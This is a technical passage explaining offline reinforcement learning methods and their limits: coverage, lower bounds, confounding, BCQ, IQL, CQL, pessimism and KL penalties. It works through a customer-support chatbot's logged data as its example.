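Xie and colleagues use a weaker measure that allows for this. It relies on the Bellman error, the difference between a value estimate and its target. For an estimate $f$, the target $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the true average reward plus the value that $f$ gives to the policy's next action. The measure considers every function $f$ that the learner could represent and finds the largest ratio between the error on the policy's steps and the error on the log's steps:

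$$\max_{f} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

If this ratio is small, an estimate that fits the log well must also fit the policy's own behaviour well. The ratio never exceeds the ordinary coverage coefficient and can be much smaller. If the learner gives both wordings the same value and users react to them in the same way, the learner's error is the same for both. The ratio is then at most 1.39, as it is for "ask, then fix".

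But the measure depends on how users would really react to the new wording, which the log can't show. If users disliked it, an estimate could fit the log perfectly and still be wrong about the new wording, and the measure would be infinite. The measure is therefore more useful for proving theorems than for checking a log. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for learning from people's comparisons of logged behaviour, still uses it to describe distribution shift. The algorithm looks for unreliable estimates by measuring how much several value networks disagree.

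### Why more of the same data may not help

The coverage coefficient does not depend on the size of the log. If the log held 100,000 conversations from the old chatbot, "ask, then escalate" would still have a coefficient of 12.5, but this would matter less because the log would contain 8,000 escalations. It would still contain no examples of "ask, then refund".

Changing how the chatbot chooses its actions would help more. Suppose it offered a refund at random in 1% of the conversations that reached state B. The next 1,000 conversations would contain about eight refunds, and the coefficient for "ask, then refund" would fall from infinity to 125. If those eight refunds had an average score of -1, with a standard error of about 0.18, that would be enough to show that refunds are worse than fixes. The random refunds would lower the chatbot's average score by only about 0.013. Jiang and Xie note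 that companies often add a little uniform randomness for this reason when they log single-step decisions.

Even with good coverage and unlimited data, a learner can still fail if it uses the wrong features. Features are numbers that summarise a state and action, and a simple learner estimates values as weighted sums of them. Fitted Q-evaluation repeatedly fits a new estimate to targets computed from the previous one. Jiang and Xie describe a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this method can diverge even with infinite data and a single feature that represents the policy's true values exactly.

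This can happen because the learner passes through many wrong estimates before it reaches the right one, and the features may be unable to represent the targets computed from the wrong ones. The usual assumption that rules this out is Bellman completeness, which means that the learner can represent the target computed from any estimate it can represent. A larger network doesn't necessarily come closer to meeting this assumption, because it can represent more estimates as well as more targets, and each added estimate has its own target.

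### What the lower bounds prove

Good features do not always make up for states and actions missing from the log. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that weighted sums of $d$ features represent the true Q-values of every policy exactly, and that the log covers every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these favorable assumptions, ordinary regression would work well for a one-step decision. For $H$ steps, they construct problems in which any algorithm needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

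With eight features, their construction works like this:

1. Each step has four ordinary states, which the log contains, and one hidden state, which it does not.
2. The hidden state's features are half the sum of the ordinary states' features, so its value is half the sum of their values.
3. If the learner overestimates all four ordinary states by 0.01, it overestimates the hidden state by 0.02.
4. One action in each ordinary state leads to the next step's hidden state. One step earlier, therefore, all four ordinary states inherit the error of 0.02, and the hidden state there gets an error of 0.04.

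Over 20 steps, this doubling multiplies an error by about a million. Random errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the learner would need about $4^{20}$ samples, or roughly a trillion, to undo it. Even a factor of 1.5 per step multiplies the error by about 3,300, so an error of 0.001 in the last reward becomes 3.3 at the start. Getting back to 0.001 would take about 11 million times as much data.

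The coverage in this construction looks perfect when measured by features, but the ordinary coverage coefficient is infinite because the log never contains the hidden states. The result therefore does not rule out reliable evaluation from logs that contain the policy's actual states and actions. Wang and colleagues also show that a manageable number of samples is enough when the shift is mild, so that the product of the factors over all steps stays small, or when the features are Bellman complete and the log covers them well.

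*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that some problems need a log whose size grows exponentially with the number of features, even when the log has no random error and the features again represent the relevant Q-values exactly. For each state and action in the log, the learner gets the exact reward and the exact probabilities of each next state, as if it had infinite data there. The result holds even if someone who knows every problem the learner might face, but not which one it will face, chooses the best possible log in advance.

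The cause this time is bootstrapping. A logged step gives the learner an equation linking the value of one action to the value of the next, and the two can cancel out. Suppose there is one feature with an unknown weight $\theta$. It equals 0.99 for the logged action and 1 for the next action, the reward is 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The equation is

$$0.99\,\theta = 0 + 0.99 \times 1 \times \theta,$$

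which is true for every $\theta$. Exact data about this step leaves the learner knowing nothing about the action's value.

In Zanette's hard problems, the informative actions lie in a tiny region of the action space whose location differs from problem to problem. A log chosen in advance would have to cover every place that region could be, while an online learner can use its first few results to work out where to look. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 11 features, Zanette's formula gives a minimum of about 1.3 million logged state-action pairs, but an online algorithm finds the best policy by trying 11 policies for one step each.

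These worst-case results prove that hard problems exist, but they don't show that a typical support log presents one. Neither rules out success in a small problem like the support chatbot's, where a log could contain every state and action. Zanette's result also applies only when the number of steps has no fixed limit. With a fixed limit $H$, exact data on $d \times H$ well-chosen state-action pairs is enough.

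### Experiments with pretrained features

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021), Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested whether errors also grow like this in less contrived problems. They tried to estimate the value of a known target policy on six standard simulated tasks. They had reason to expect good features, which came from neural networks already trained on the same task. Each log was also favourable because it included many episodes from the target policy itself. They then added data from random or weaker policies.

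One experiment on Walker-2d, a simulated two-legged robot, started with a million samples from the target policy. Adding two million samples from random behaviour made the estimates worse, and adding more made them worse still. Yet the first mixture covered the target policy well, since a third of it came from that policy and the coverage coefficient therefore could not have been much above 3. The original samples were all still in the log, but the learner now had to fit the random behaviour with the same features.

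Errors grew substantially across the six tasks even under fairly mild shifts, whichever kind of data the researchers added and even though they tuned the algorithm's settings. They conclude that features good enough for ordinary prediction may not be good enough here. They also note that batch learning has succeeded in some realistic applications. The experiments used weighted sums of fixed features, so they don't show how often a network that keeps adjusting its features would fail.

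Their analysis suggests a test that a company could run on its own log. Let each row of $\Phi$ hold the features of one logged step, and let the same row of $\bar\Phi$ hold the features of the next state combined with the target policy's action there. Leaving out a small stabilising term, compute

$$L = (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top \bar\Phi.$$

If any eigenvalue of $\gamma L$ has magnitude greater than 1, repeated fitting generally makes errors grow. This is close to the eigenvalue condition for self-excitation, applied to fixed features. Passing the test shows only that errors won't grow without limit. "Ask, then refund" could pass because the conversation ends before the error can grow.

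### Checks on a real log

The simplest check is to count how often the log contains the actions the new policy prefers. For a chatbot that writes its own replies, the company must first sort replies and situations into types. Broad types can hide gaps in coverage. If only five of the 720 fixes in state B involved billing, the log would provide little evidence about a policy that offers fixes for billing problems.

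Alternatively, the company can train a model to predict the old chatbot's action from the conversation so far. If the model gives the new policy's choice a very low probability, the log probably has few examples of that choice in similar conversations. A high probability is weaker evidence that the log covers the choice, because the model is also a neural network and can be wrong about unfamiliar conversations.

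Both checks use only logged states, so they can miss new situations that the policy would create. A useful further check is to count the conversations in which the old chatbot made the new policy's choice at every turn. If two chatbots had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each turn, they would agree on every turn of a 20-turn conversation only about 12% of the time.

The company should also find out whether the old system recorded the probability of each action when it made its choice. With no refunds in 800 chances, the true refund rate could be zero, or it could plausibly be as high as 0.4%. Recorded probabilities would show whether refunds were impossible or just rare, and whether the old chatbot made random choices at all. If it always chose the same action in a given state, the log has no evidence about the alternatives in that state.

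If nobody recorded the probabilities, the company has to estimate them. This is easy in the example, where 720 fixes in 800 visits to state B give 0.9. With real transcripts, the estimates depend on a model, and errors in them carry over into any method that divides by these probabilities. *Pointwise or Pairwise* mentions a similar difficulty with the pessimistic method it studies, which requires the coverage coefficient of every candidate policy.

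### When the log leaves out what the decision-maker knew

Even a log that covers every action well can give a misleading estimate of a policy's value if whoever made the decisions acted on information that affects the outcome but is missing from the log. Statisticians call such information a hidden confounder.

Suppose the old chatbot's choice in state B depended on a diagnostic code showing whether the problem was easy or hard. It escalated hard problems more often, but the log doesn't include the code.

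| Problem | Fixes | Mean score | Escalations | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 640 | 0.8 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Hard | 80 | -0.1 | 60 | 0.2 |
| All, as the log shows them | 720 | 0.7 | 80 | 0.4 |

Escalating is better for both easy and hard problems, but the company sees only the last row, where fixing looks better because most of the escalated problems were hard. In state B, the chatbot would average 0.64 by always fixing and 0.86 by always escalating. The coverage coefficients are the same as before, and a larger log would only make the misleading averages more precise.

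Recorded probabilities would reveal the problem and help correct it. The old chatbot escalated 3% of easy problems and 43% of hard ones, so the log would show two very different probabilities for what looked like the same state. If the company weights each escalation by 1 divided by its recorded probability, the 20 escalated easy problems represent all 660 easy ones and the 60 escalated hard problems represent all 140 hard ones, which gives the correct estimate of 0.86.

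People don't record probabilities when they make decisions, so logs of human decisions need other remedies. The best is to record everything the person could see. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* discusses what to do when that is no longer possible, using airline tickets as an example. Prices and sales both rise in the holidays, so a model trained on data that omits holidays may predict that raising prices increases sales. The thesis uses instrumental variables, which affect the action and influence the outcome only through it. Fuel costs are one candidate, since they change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly.

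For the chatbot, the number of human colleagues on duty might serve as an instrument if it changed how often the chatbot escalated. But fewer colleagues could also mean longer waits, which would lower scores directly and invalidate the method. The company usually can't rule this out from the log alone, so it would have to ask the people who ran the support desk.

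## Keeping the policy to logged actions, or marking down the others

Once the company knows that its log contains no refunds, it can keep the new chatbot from offering them by removing refunds from the actions the policy may choose. Alternatively, it can leave refunds available but give them such a low value that the policy never picks them. Both approaches have the same result for refunds, but they differ for actions that are rare in the log, such as escalating.

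### Choosing only among logged actions

The simplest restriction is batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced alongside their account of extrapolation error. It makes one change to the Q-learning update. The maximum now covers only the actions that the log contains in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \text{log}} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

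In state B the maximum covers fixing and escalating, so a wrong guess of 1.2 for refunds never enters the target for asking.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy that uses only logged state-action pairs, provided the problem is deterministic and the log is coherent. Starting from any state in the log, that policy gets at least as much reward as the one that produced the log. In a deterministic problem, an action always has the same result in a given state. A log is coherent if, whenever a logged step leads to some state, the log also contains a step from that state, unless the episode ended there. Any log of complete conversations meets this second condition.

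The new policy can earn more by combining parts of different episodes, which researchers call stitching. Suppose one conversation opened with a good question but ended in a needless escalation. Another opened badly but reached the same state and ended with a fix that worked. The new policy can open like the first conversation and end like the second, even though no logged conversation did both.

The proof assumes that one example is enough to show what an action does. Under this restriction, an action logged once is as acceptable as one logged 720 times. But the support chatbot's users give varying scores, so one example can mislead. If the log had only one escalation, it would have about a 27% chance of scoring above 0.7, and the learner would then escalate every time.

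### How BCQ extends the restriction to neural networks

With whole transcripts as states, the list of actions logged in a state usually has one entry. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) therefore learns which actions the old policy would plausibly have taken. Fujimoto and colleagues designed it for continuous actions such as motor commands. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model, which learns to imitate the log, proposes $n$ actions for the current state.
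2. A perturbation network shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ towards a higher estimated value. This gives the policy access to nearby actions without a huge number of proposals.
3. A Q-network scores the shifted proposals, and the policy takes the one with the highest score.

During training, BCQ uses a pair of Q-networks, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and gives more weight to the lower of their two estimates. With $a_i$ standing for the shifted proposals, the target is

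$$r + \gamma \max_{a_i}\Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big].$$

Suppose the two networks estimate the value of a refund as 1.2 and -0.3, both estimate the value of a fix as 0.7, and $\lambda$ is 0.75. The combined value of a refund is $0.75 \times (-0.3) + 0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.075$, and that of a fix is 0.7, so the policy would choose the fix even if the generative model proposed a refund.

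The settings $n$ and $\Phi$ move BCQ between imitation and Q-learning. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the policy imitates the log by taking the action the generative model proposes. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ widens to the full range of actions, the policy approaches ordinary Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated value among all actions. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$ on a log of expert behaviour, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

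A large $n$ is risky if the generative model is poor. Suppose the model wrongly gives refunds a probability of 2% in state B. The chance of at least one refund is 18% among 10 proposals and 87% among 100. If both Q-networks overrate refunds at 1.2, the policy will choose a refund whenever the model proposes one.

For problems with a short list of actions, Fujimoto and colleagues replaced sampling with a threshold. Discrete BCQ estimates the old policy's probability for each action, divides it by the probability of the most likely action, and drops any action whose ratio is below the threshold. In state B the ratios are 1 for fixing, 0.11 for escalating and 0 for refunding. A threshold of 0.05 would keep fixing and escalating, and would still exclude refunding if the model wrongly estimated its probability at 2%. A threshold of 0.3 would keep only fixing. The method becomes Q-learning when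 the threshold is 0 and imitates the log when it is 1.

### BCQ on Hopper and on imperfect demonstrations

Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the same Hopper tasks where unconstrained agents had done much worse than the agents that produced the logs. They also added a task with imperfect demonstrations. An expert controlled the robot for 100,000 steps but took a random action 30% of the time, and they added noise to the expert's other actions.

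BCQ was the only method that matched or beat the logged behaviour on every task, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy the logged actions, did best on the pure expert log, where there was nothing to correct. On the imperfect demonstrations, both cloning and standard reinforcement learning did poorly, while BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator, apparently by learning which logged actions were mistakes.

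These results all used the same settings. With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after 750,000 or more updates. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the log. The policy still performed well, which they attribute to its similarity to imitation learning.

That resemblance also limits BCQ. In most games of the Atari benchmark, the discrete version only matched the old policy without its noise.

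### Learning without valuing unlogged actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) does not need BCQ's model of the old policy to decide which actions to consider, because its value estimates use only logged actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, start from a target that uses the action the old policy took next. Averaged over the log, this target gives the value of the old behaviour, which is 0.67 for asking a question.

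There is no extrapolation in that figure, but it is the value of carrying on as before. The company wants 0.7, the value of asking and then doing the best logged thing. IQL gets close by replacing the average with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high values. It fits a state value $V(s)$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{log}}\big[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big], \qquad L_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau u^2 & \text{if } u \ge 0 \\ (1-\tau)\,u^2 & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

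At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$, setting $V$ too low costs nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount, so $V$ settles closer to the best logged action. How close depends on how often the old policy took that action:

| $\tau$ | Value of state B with fixes in 90% of visits | Value of state B if fixes had been only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
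| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as $\tau$ approaches 1, the value approaches the best that logged actions can achieve. But setting $\tau$ close to 1 makes the fitting harder, so practitioners have to tune it.

IQL then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$ with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the random outcomes of each action. If IQL applied the expectile to the whole target, an action that happened to lead to a good state once would look like a good action. IQL therefore uses the expectile only in the first fit, where it favours better actions.

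IQL turns these values into a policy by imitating the log, with each logged action weighted by $\exp\big(b\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$. In state B, a fix is worth 0.3 more than an escalation. With $b = 0$, the policy copies the old chatbot and offers a fix 90% of the time. This rises to 96% with $b = 3$ and more than 99% with $b = 10$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, concludes more generally that a policy can improve on its log without maximising over actions the log does not support. However, the policy is a neural network, so after release it may still produce an unlogged action in an unfamiliar conversation.

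Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with a method that improves on the old policy's values only once. They used a small U-shaped maze and a log of one perfect run and 99 random ones. Because most logged runs wandered away from the goal, the simpler method learned values that fell too quickly with distance from it, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL's values were close to optimal.

TD3+BC is simpler still. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds one term to TD3's policy update to pull the policy's action towards the logged one. TD3+BC matched the leading batch methods of its time.

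### Pessimism and its guarantee

A pessimistic learner lowers each action's estimated value instead of ruling the action in or out. It subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger when less evidence supports the action, and then picks the action with the highest result. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) and *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021) analyse this principle.

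When the learner can count actions, a natural margin is 1 divided by the square root of the count. In state B this gives:

| Action | Times in the log | Mean score | Margin | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a fix | 720 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| Escalate | 80 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Offer a refund | 0 | None | None | -2 |

A refund gets -2 because that is the lowest score a user can give. The margin for the other two actions is two standard errors, since the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. One step earlier, asking gets $0.66 - 1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.63$ and an immediate fix gets $0.5 - 1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.43$. The learner therefore asks and then offers a fix, which is the best policy the log can support.

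The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose each estimate is within its margin $m(a)$ of the true value $Q(a)$. The low estimate $L(a)$ is then never above the true value and never more than $2m(a)$ below it. If the learner picks $\hat a$ because it has the highest low estimate, then for any other action $a$,

$$Q(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a) \ge L(a) \ge Q(a) - 2m(a).$$

So the chosen action is at most $2m(a)$ worse than $a$. If $a$ is a fix, this gap is at most about 0.07, however uncertain the estimates for refunds are. A learner that picked the action with the highest ordinary estimate would have a bound of $m(a) + m(\hat a)$, which is useless if $\hat a$ is a refund.

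Over several steps, the margins add up along the path of the comparison policy, so coverage of one good policy can be enough for a pessimistic learner. For "ask, then fix", the bound is $2 \times (0.035 + 0.037) \approx 0.15$, although the actual loss in the example is zero.

The guarantee is useful only for comparing the learned policy with policies the log covers. Even if users loved refunds, the pessimistic learner would never offer one. It would also be slow to adopt a rare action that was slightly better. If the 80 escalations had averaged 0.75, their low estimate would be 0.64, just below the 0.66 for a fix. With ten times as many conversations and the same averages, the low estimates would be 0.71 for escalating and 0.69 for a fix, so the learner would switch to escalating.

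Counting doesn't work when every transcript is unique, so Zhang and colleagues base the margin on the disagreement between two Q-networks. They subtract a multiple of it from the average of the two estimates. If the networks value a refund at 1.2 and -0.3, the disagreement is 0.75, half the gap between them. With a multiple of 1, the result is $0.45 - 0.75 = -0.3$, the lower of the two estimates.

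### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of unlogged actions without measuring uncertainty at all. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training loss. Writing $y$ for the ordinary target and $c$ for the weight of the penalty, the learner minimises

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \beta}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

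- **The logarithm** is a smooth version of the maximum. Minimising it pushes estimates down, and the highest estimates get the strongest push.
- **The average over $\beta$** has a minus sign, so it pushes up the estimates of logged actions in proportion to how often the old policy took them.
- **The squared error** holds the estimates near the ordinary targets, but only for actions in the log.

In state B, the estimates are 0.7 for a fix, 0.4 for escalating and 1.2 for a refund. The logarithm pushes them down in shares of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.49, while the upward push is 0.9, 0.1 and 0. On balance, the penalty raises the estimate for a fix, slightly lowers the one for escalating and lowers the one for a refund most. Logged scores limit how far the first two can move. No logged score counters the penalty on a refund, so its estimate keeps falling until the policy prefers a fix.

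The size of the markdown is easiest to see in a variant that pushes down the actions of the policy under evaluation. If the learner keeps its estimates in a table, the result is

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - c\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

With $c = 0.1$, a policy that always offers a fix in state B gets a value of $0.7 - 0.1 \times (1/0.9 - 1) \approx 0.69$. A policy that always escalates gets $0.4 - 0.1 \times (1/0.1 - 1) = -0.5$. CQL lowers the value of escalating far more because the old chatbot rarely escalated.

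Kumar and colleagues prove that if $c$ is large enough, CQL's estimate of a policy's average value in each logged state is, with high probability, no higher than the true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high. For the policy that always fixes, the formula gives escalating a value of 0.5, but its true value is 0.4. Leaving out the upward push would give a lower bound for each action, but the estimates would be lower than necessary. For example, the estimated value of a fix would drop to 0.59.

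The proof assumes that the old policy gave every action some probability, so it doesn't strictly cover refunds. During training, the bound also requires the policy to change slowly between updates. Kumar and colleagues add a guarantee that, with high probability, the trained policy will do at most a stated amount worse than the old one. That amount shrinks as the log contains more examples of each state. In experiments on three tasks, CQL underestimated the returns its policies earned, while the methods it was compared with tended to overestimate.

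In his thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, Kumar (2023) argues that conservative value estimates allow larger improvements than restricting the policy to the log's actions. The best evidence comes from logs that mix behaviours. D4RL is a standard collection of logs from simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 means random behaviour and 100 means an expert. On three D4RL logs that combined random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 92.5, 91.1 and 110.5. The best of the methods that keep the policy close to a model of the old one scored 30.2, 2.7 and 11.1. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a model is hard to fit when the data come from several sources.

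On logs from a single policy, CQL roughly matched or slightly beat the best earlier methods. Its advantage also depended on the amount of data. With 1% of the Atari training histories, it scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, against 384 for the next best method. With 10%, it fell behind on two of the five games.

### When caution goes too far

CQL's penalty disappears only when the new policy copies the old one exactly, so a large enough penalty brings back the logged behaviour. Suppose the 80 escalations in state B had averaged 0.9, well above the 0.7 for a fix. The company would want to escalate every time. For the variant above, the best policy under the penalty escalates with probability

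$$0.1 \times \left(1 + \frac{0.9 - 0.72}{2c}\right),$$

up to a maximum of 1, where 0.72 is the old chatbot's average in state B. With $c = 0.01$ the chatbot always escalates. With $c = 0.1$ it escalates 19% of the time, and with $c = 1$ about 11%, hardly more than the old chatbot's 10%.

More data would not change these percentages unless someone also lowered $c$. The count-based learner would value escalating at $0.9 - 0.11 = 0.79$ and choose it every time, and its margins would keep shrinking as the log grew, without anyone adjusting them. Kumar and colleagues note that a larger log allows a smaller penalty, but the company still has to choose the right one.

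*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a similar effect on simulated robots. CQL's performance fell as the share of random behaviour in a mixed log increased, probably because staying close to such a log increasingly means acting at random.

Restricting the actions can also make the policy too conservative, as in discrete BCQ when the threshold is too high. If the behaviour model is wrong, the restriction can instead be too loose, because a bad action that the model assigns too high a probability passes the filter and keeps its inflated value.

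### How the methods compare

Kostrikov and colleagues compared the main methods on D4RL. The scores below are averages over nine logs of walking and running robots and six logs of a four-legged robot in a maze.

| Method | Walking and running | Mazes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 51.9 | 16.7 | 10 minutes |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 | 22.4 | 10 minutes |
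| TD3+BC | 75.3 | 27.3 | 20 minutes |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 | 80 minutes |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 | 20 minutes |

On the walking and running tasks, the three batch methods score within about two points of each other, and cloning the best episodes comes close. Those logs contain many near-optimal episodes to copy. Most of the maze logs contain few or none, so a policy has to combine pieces of different runs, and CQL and IQL have a large advantage there.

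Differences in implementation can matter more than differences between methods. When Kostrikov and colleagues trained CQL on the same mazes for a later experiment, it averaged about 25, half its score in the table. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) changed individual details of IQL, such as the policy's learning rate or the reward scaling. Five of these changes each cut IQL's total score by 14% to 17%, while IQL leads CQL by only about 7% across all 15 logs in the table.

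A good score doesn't prove that a method has learned from the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used batch methods to train policies on deliberately wrong rewards, such as all zeros or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The policies still did well on many benchmark logs. They explain that pessimism encourages the learner to stay near the log, and that many logs contain mostly sensible behaviour.

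If every score in the support chatbot's log were replaced by 0, the count-based low estimates in state B would be -0.04 for a fix, -0.11 for escalating and -2 for a refund. The learner would still offer a fix, because it is the most common action. In state A, though, it would narrowly prefer an immediate fix to asking, because asking makes the path longer and a longer path accumulates more margins. The company can run this test on its own log. If training with all scores set to 0 produces the same policy, the users' scores contributed nothing to it.

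Better value estimates do not always lead to better policies either. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that how a method turns its values into a policy often affects performance more than how it learns those values. Weighted imitation of the kind IQL uses often makes poor use of good values. Poor behavior in states unlike those in the log, which the policy meets only after deployment, also often limited performance.

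Zhang and colleagues recently added a pessimistic adjustment to TD3+BC and measured the gap between estimated and actual returns. On three HalfCheetah logs, the gap shrank by 87 to 95%, but the scores changed by less than two points. On one of the mazes, the gap shrank by 28% and the score rose from 10.6 to 87.4. A company therefore can't assume that halving the error in its estimates will noticeably improve its chatbot.

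Benchmark scores may also depend on information that a company with only a log would not have. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) criticises researchers for tuning supposedly offline methods through extensive, unreported trials in the real task. It proposes that researchers report how many such trials they used for each comparison.

Newer methods score higher. In the 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a method whose policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers averages 87.9 on the walking and running logs and 69.6 on the mazes. Their pessimistic adjustment raises these to 90.1 and 79.7. But the comparison's IQL totals are identical to those from 2021, which suggests they come from the earlier paper, so differences in implementation may account for some of the gain over IQL.

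Zhang and colleagues also used NeoRL-2, a set of seven tasks with realistic complications such as delays and outside influences. TD3+BC averaged 64.1 and CQL 56.7. The whole difference comes from one task, controlling blood sugar in a simulated patient, where TD3+BC scored 74.2 and CQL 11.0. CQL averaged higher on the other six. A company that looked only at the overall averages might reject the method better suited to its own problem.

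### Which remedy suits which log

If competent staff or a well-tested program produced the log, keeping the policy to logged actions is a sensible start. TD3+BC suits continuous actions, and discrete BCQ suits a short list of replies. Cloning the best episodes is worth trying first, since it takes little compute and did nearly as well on the walking robots.

CQL has the stronger record when the log mixes good and bad behaviour from several sources, provided someone tunes the penalty. IQL is attractive when success requires stitching together parts of different logged trajectories, or when the policy will keep learning after deployment. In the mazes, a million steps of online training raised IQL's total score from 370 to 474. On three tasks with a simulated robot hand, the same amount of online training lowered CQL's total from about 31 to 10.

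The support chatbot has only two states and a handful of actions, so counting and subtracting a margin is enough, without any of these networks. Anyone at the company can check the result.

No single method has been shown to be best for larger problems. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) treat the choice of algorithm as another setting to vary, because no method that combines a log with later online training is best everywhere. They trained policies with two recent relatives of CQL and TD3+BC, then continued training them online. Some policies improved, some stalled and some got worse. Even with the same method and settings, a different random start could change the outcome. A company should therefore expect to train several candidates.

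## Penalising divergence from a reference policy

A company can also discourage a new policy from straying by charging it for differing from a policy it already trusts, called the reference policy. The usual charge is the KL divergence, which for one state is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the new policy matches the reference policy, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on actions that the reference rarely takes. Developers of language models widely use this penalty in the hope that it keeps a model to outputs whose reward estimates are reliable.

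### The objective for a single decision

In each state, the learner chooses the action probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $c$ is the weight of the penalty. To solve this, define

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/c}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/c}.$$

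Substituting this into the objective gives $c \log Z(s) - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

The solution multiplies each action's reference probability by the exponential of its estimated value divided by $c$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value when $c$ is small, and stays close to the reference when $c$ is large. An action that the reference never takes still has zero probability, however high its estimated value.

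Some systems cap the divergence instead of penalising it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that the two approaches are equivalent, because the best policy for a given penalty weight also has the highest reward among all policies that diverge no further than it does.

### A wrong estimate for refunds

If the reference were exactly the old support chatbot, it would rule out refunds. But a neural network trained to imitate that chatbot would usually give every action some probability. Suppose the reference in state B offers a fix with probability 0.89, escalates with probability 0.10 and offers a refund with probability 0.01. The estimated values of these actions are 0.7, 0.4 and 1.2, respectively, but a refund actually earns -1.

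| Penalty weight | Fix | Escalate | Refund | Estimated average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.2% | 62% | 1.01 | -0.36 |
| 0.2 | 86% | 2.2% | 12% | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0.70 | 0.636 |
| 1 | 91% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 0.69 | 0.649 |
| Reference policy | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.675 | 0.653 |

The estimate for a refund is 0.5 higher than for a fix. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of a refund by $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$, which outweighs the reference policy's odds of 89 to 1 against it. With a weight of 1, the factor is only 1.65.

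In this example, no penalty weight produces a policy better than the reference policy. As the weight falls, the policy offers more refunds and its true average drops steadily. The penalty limits the harm from the wrong estimate but does not correct the estimate.

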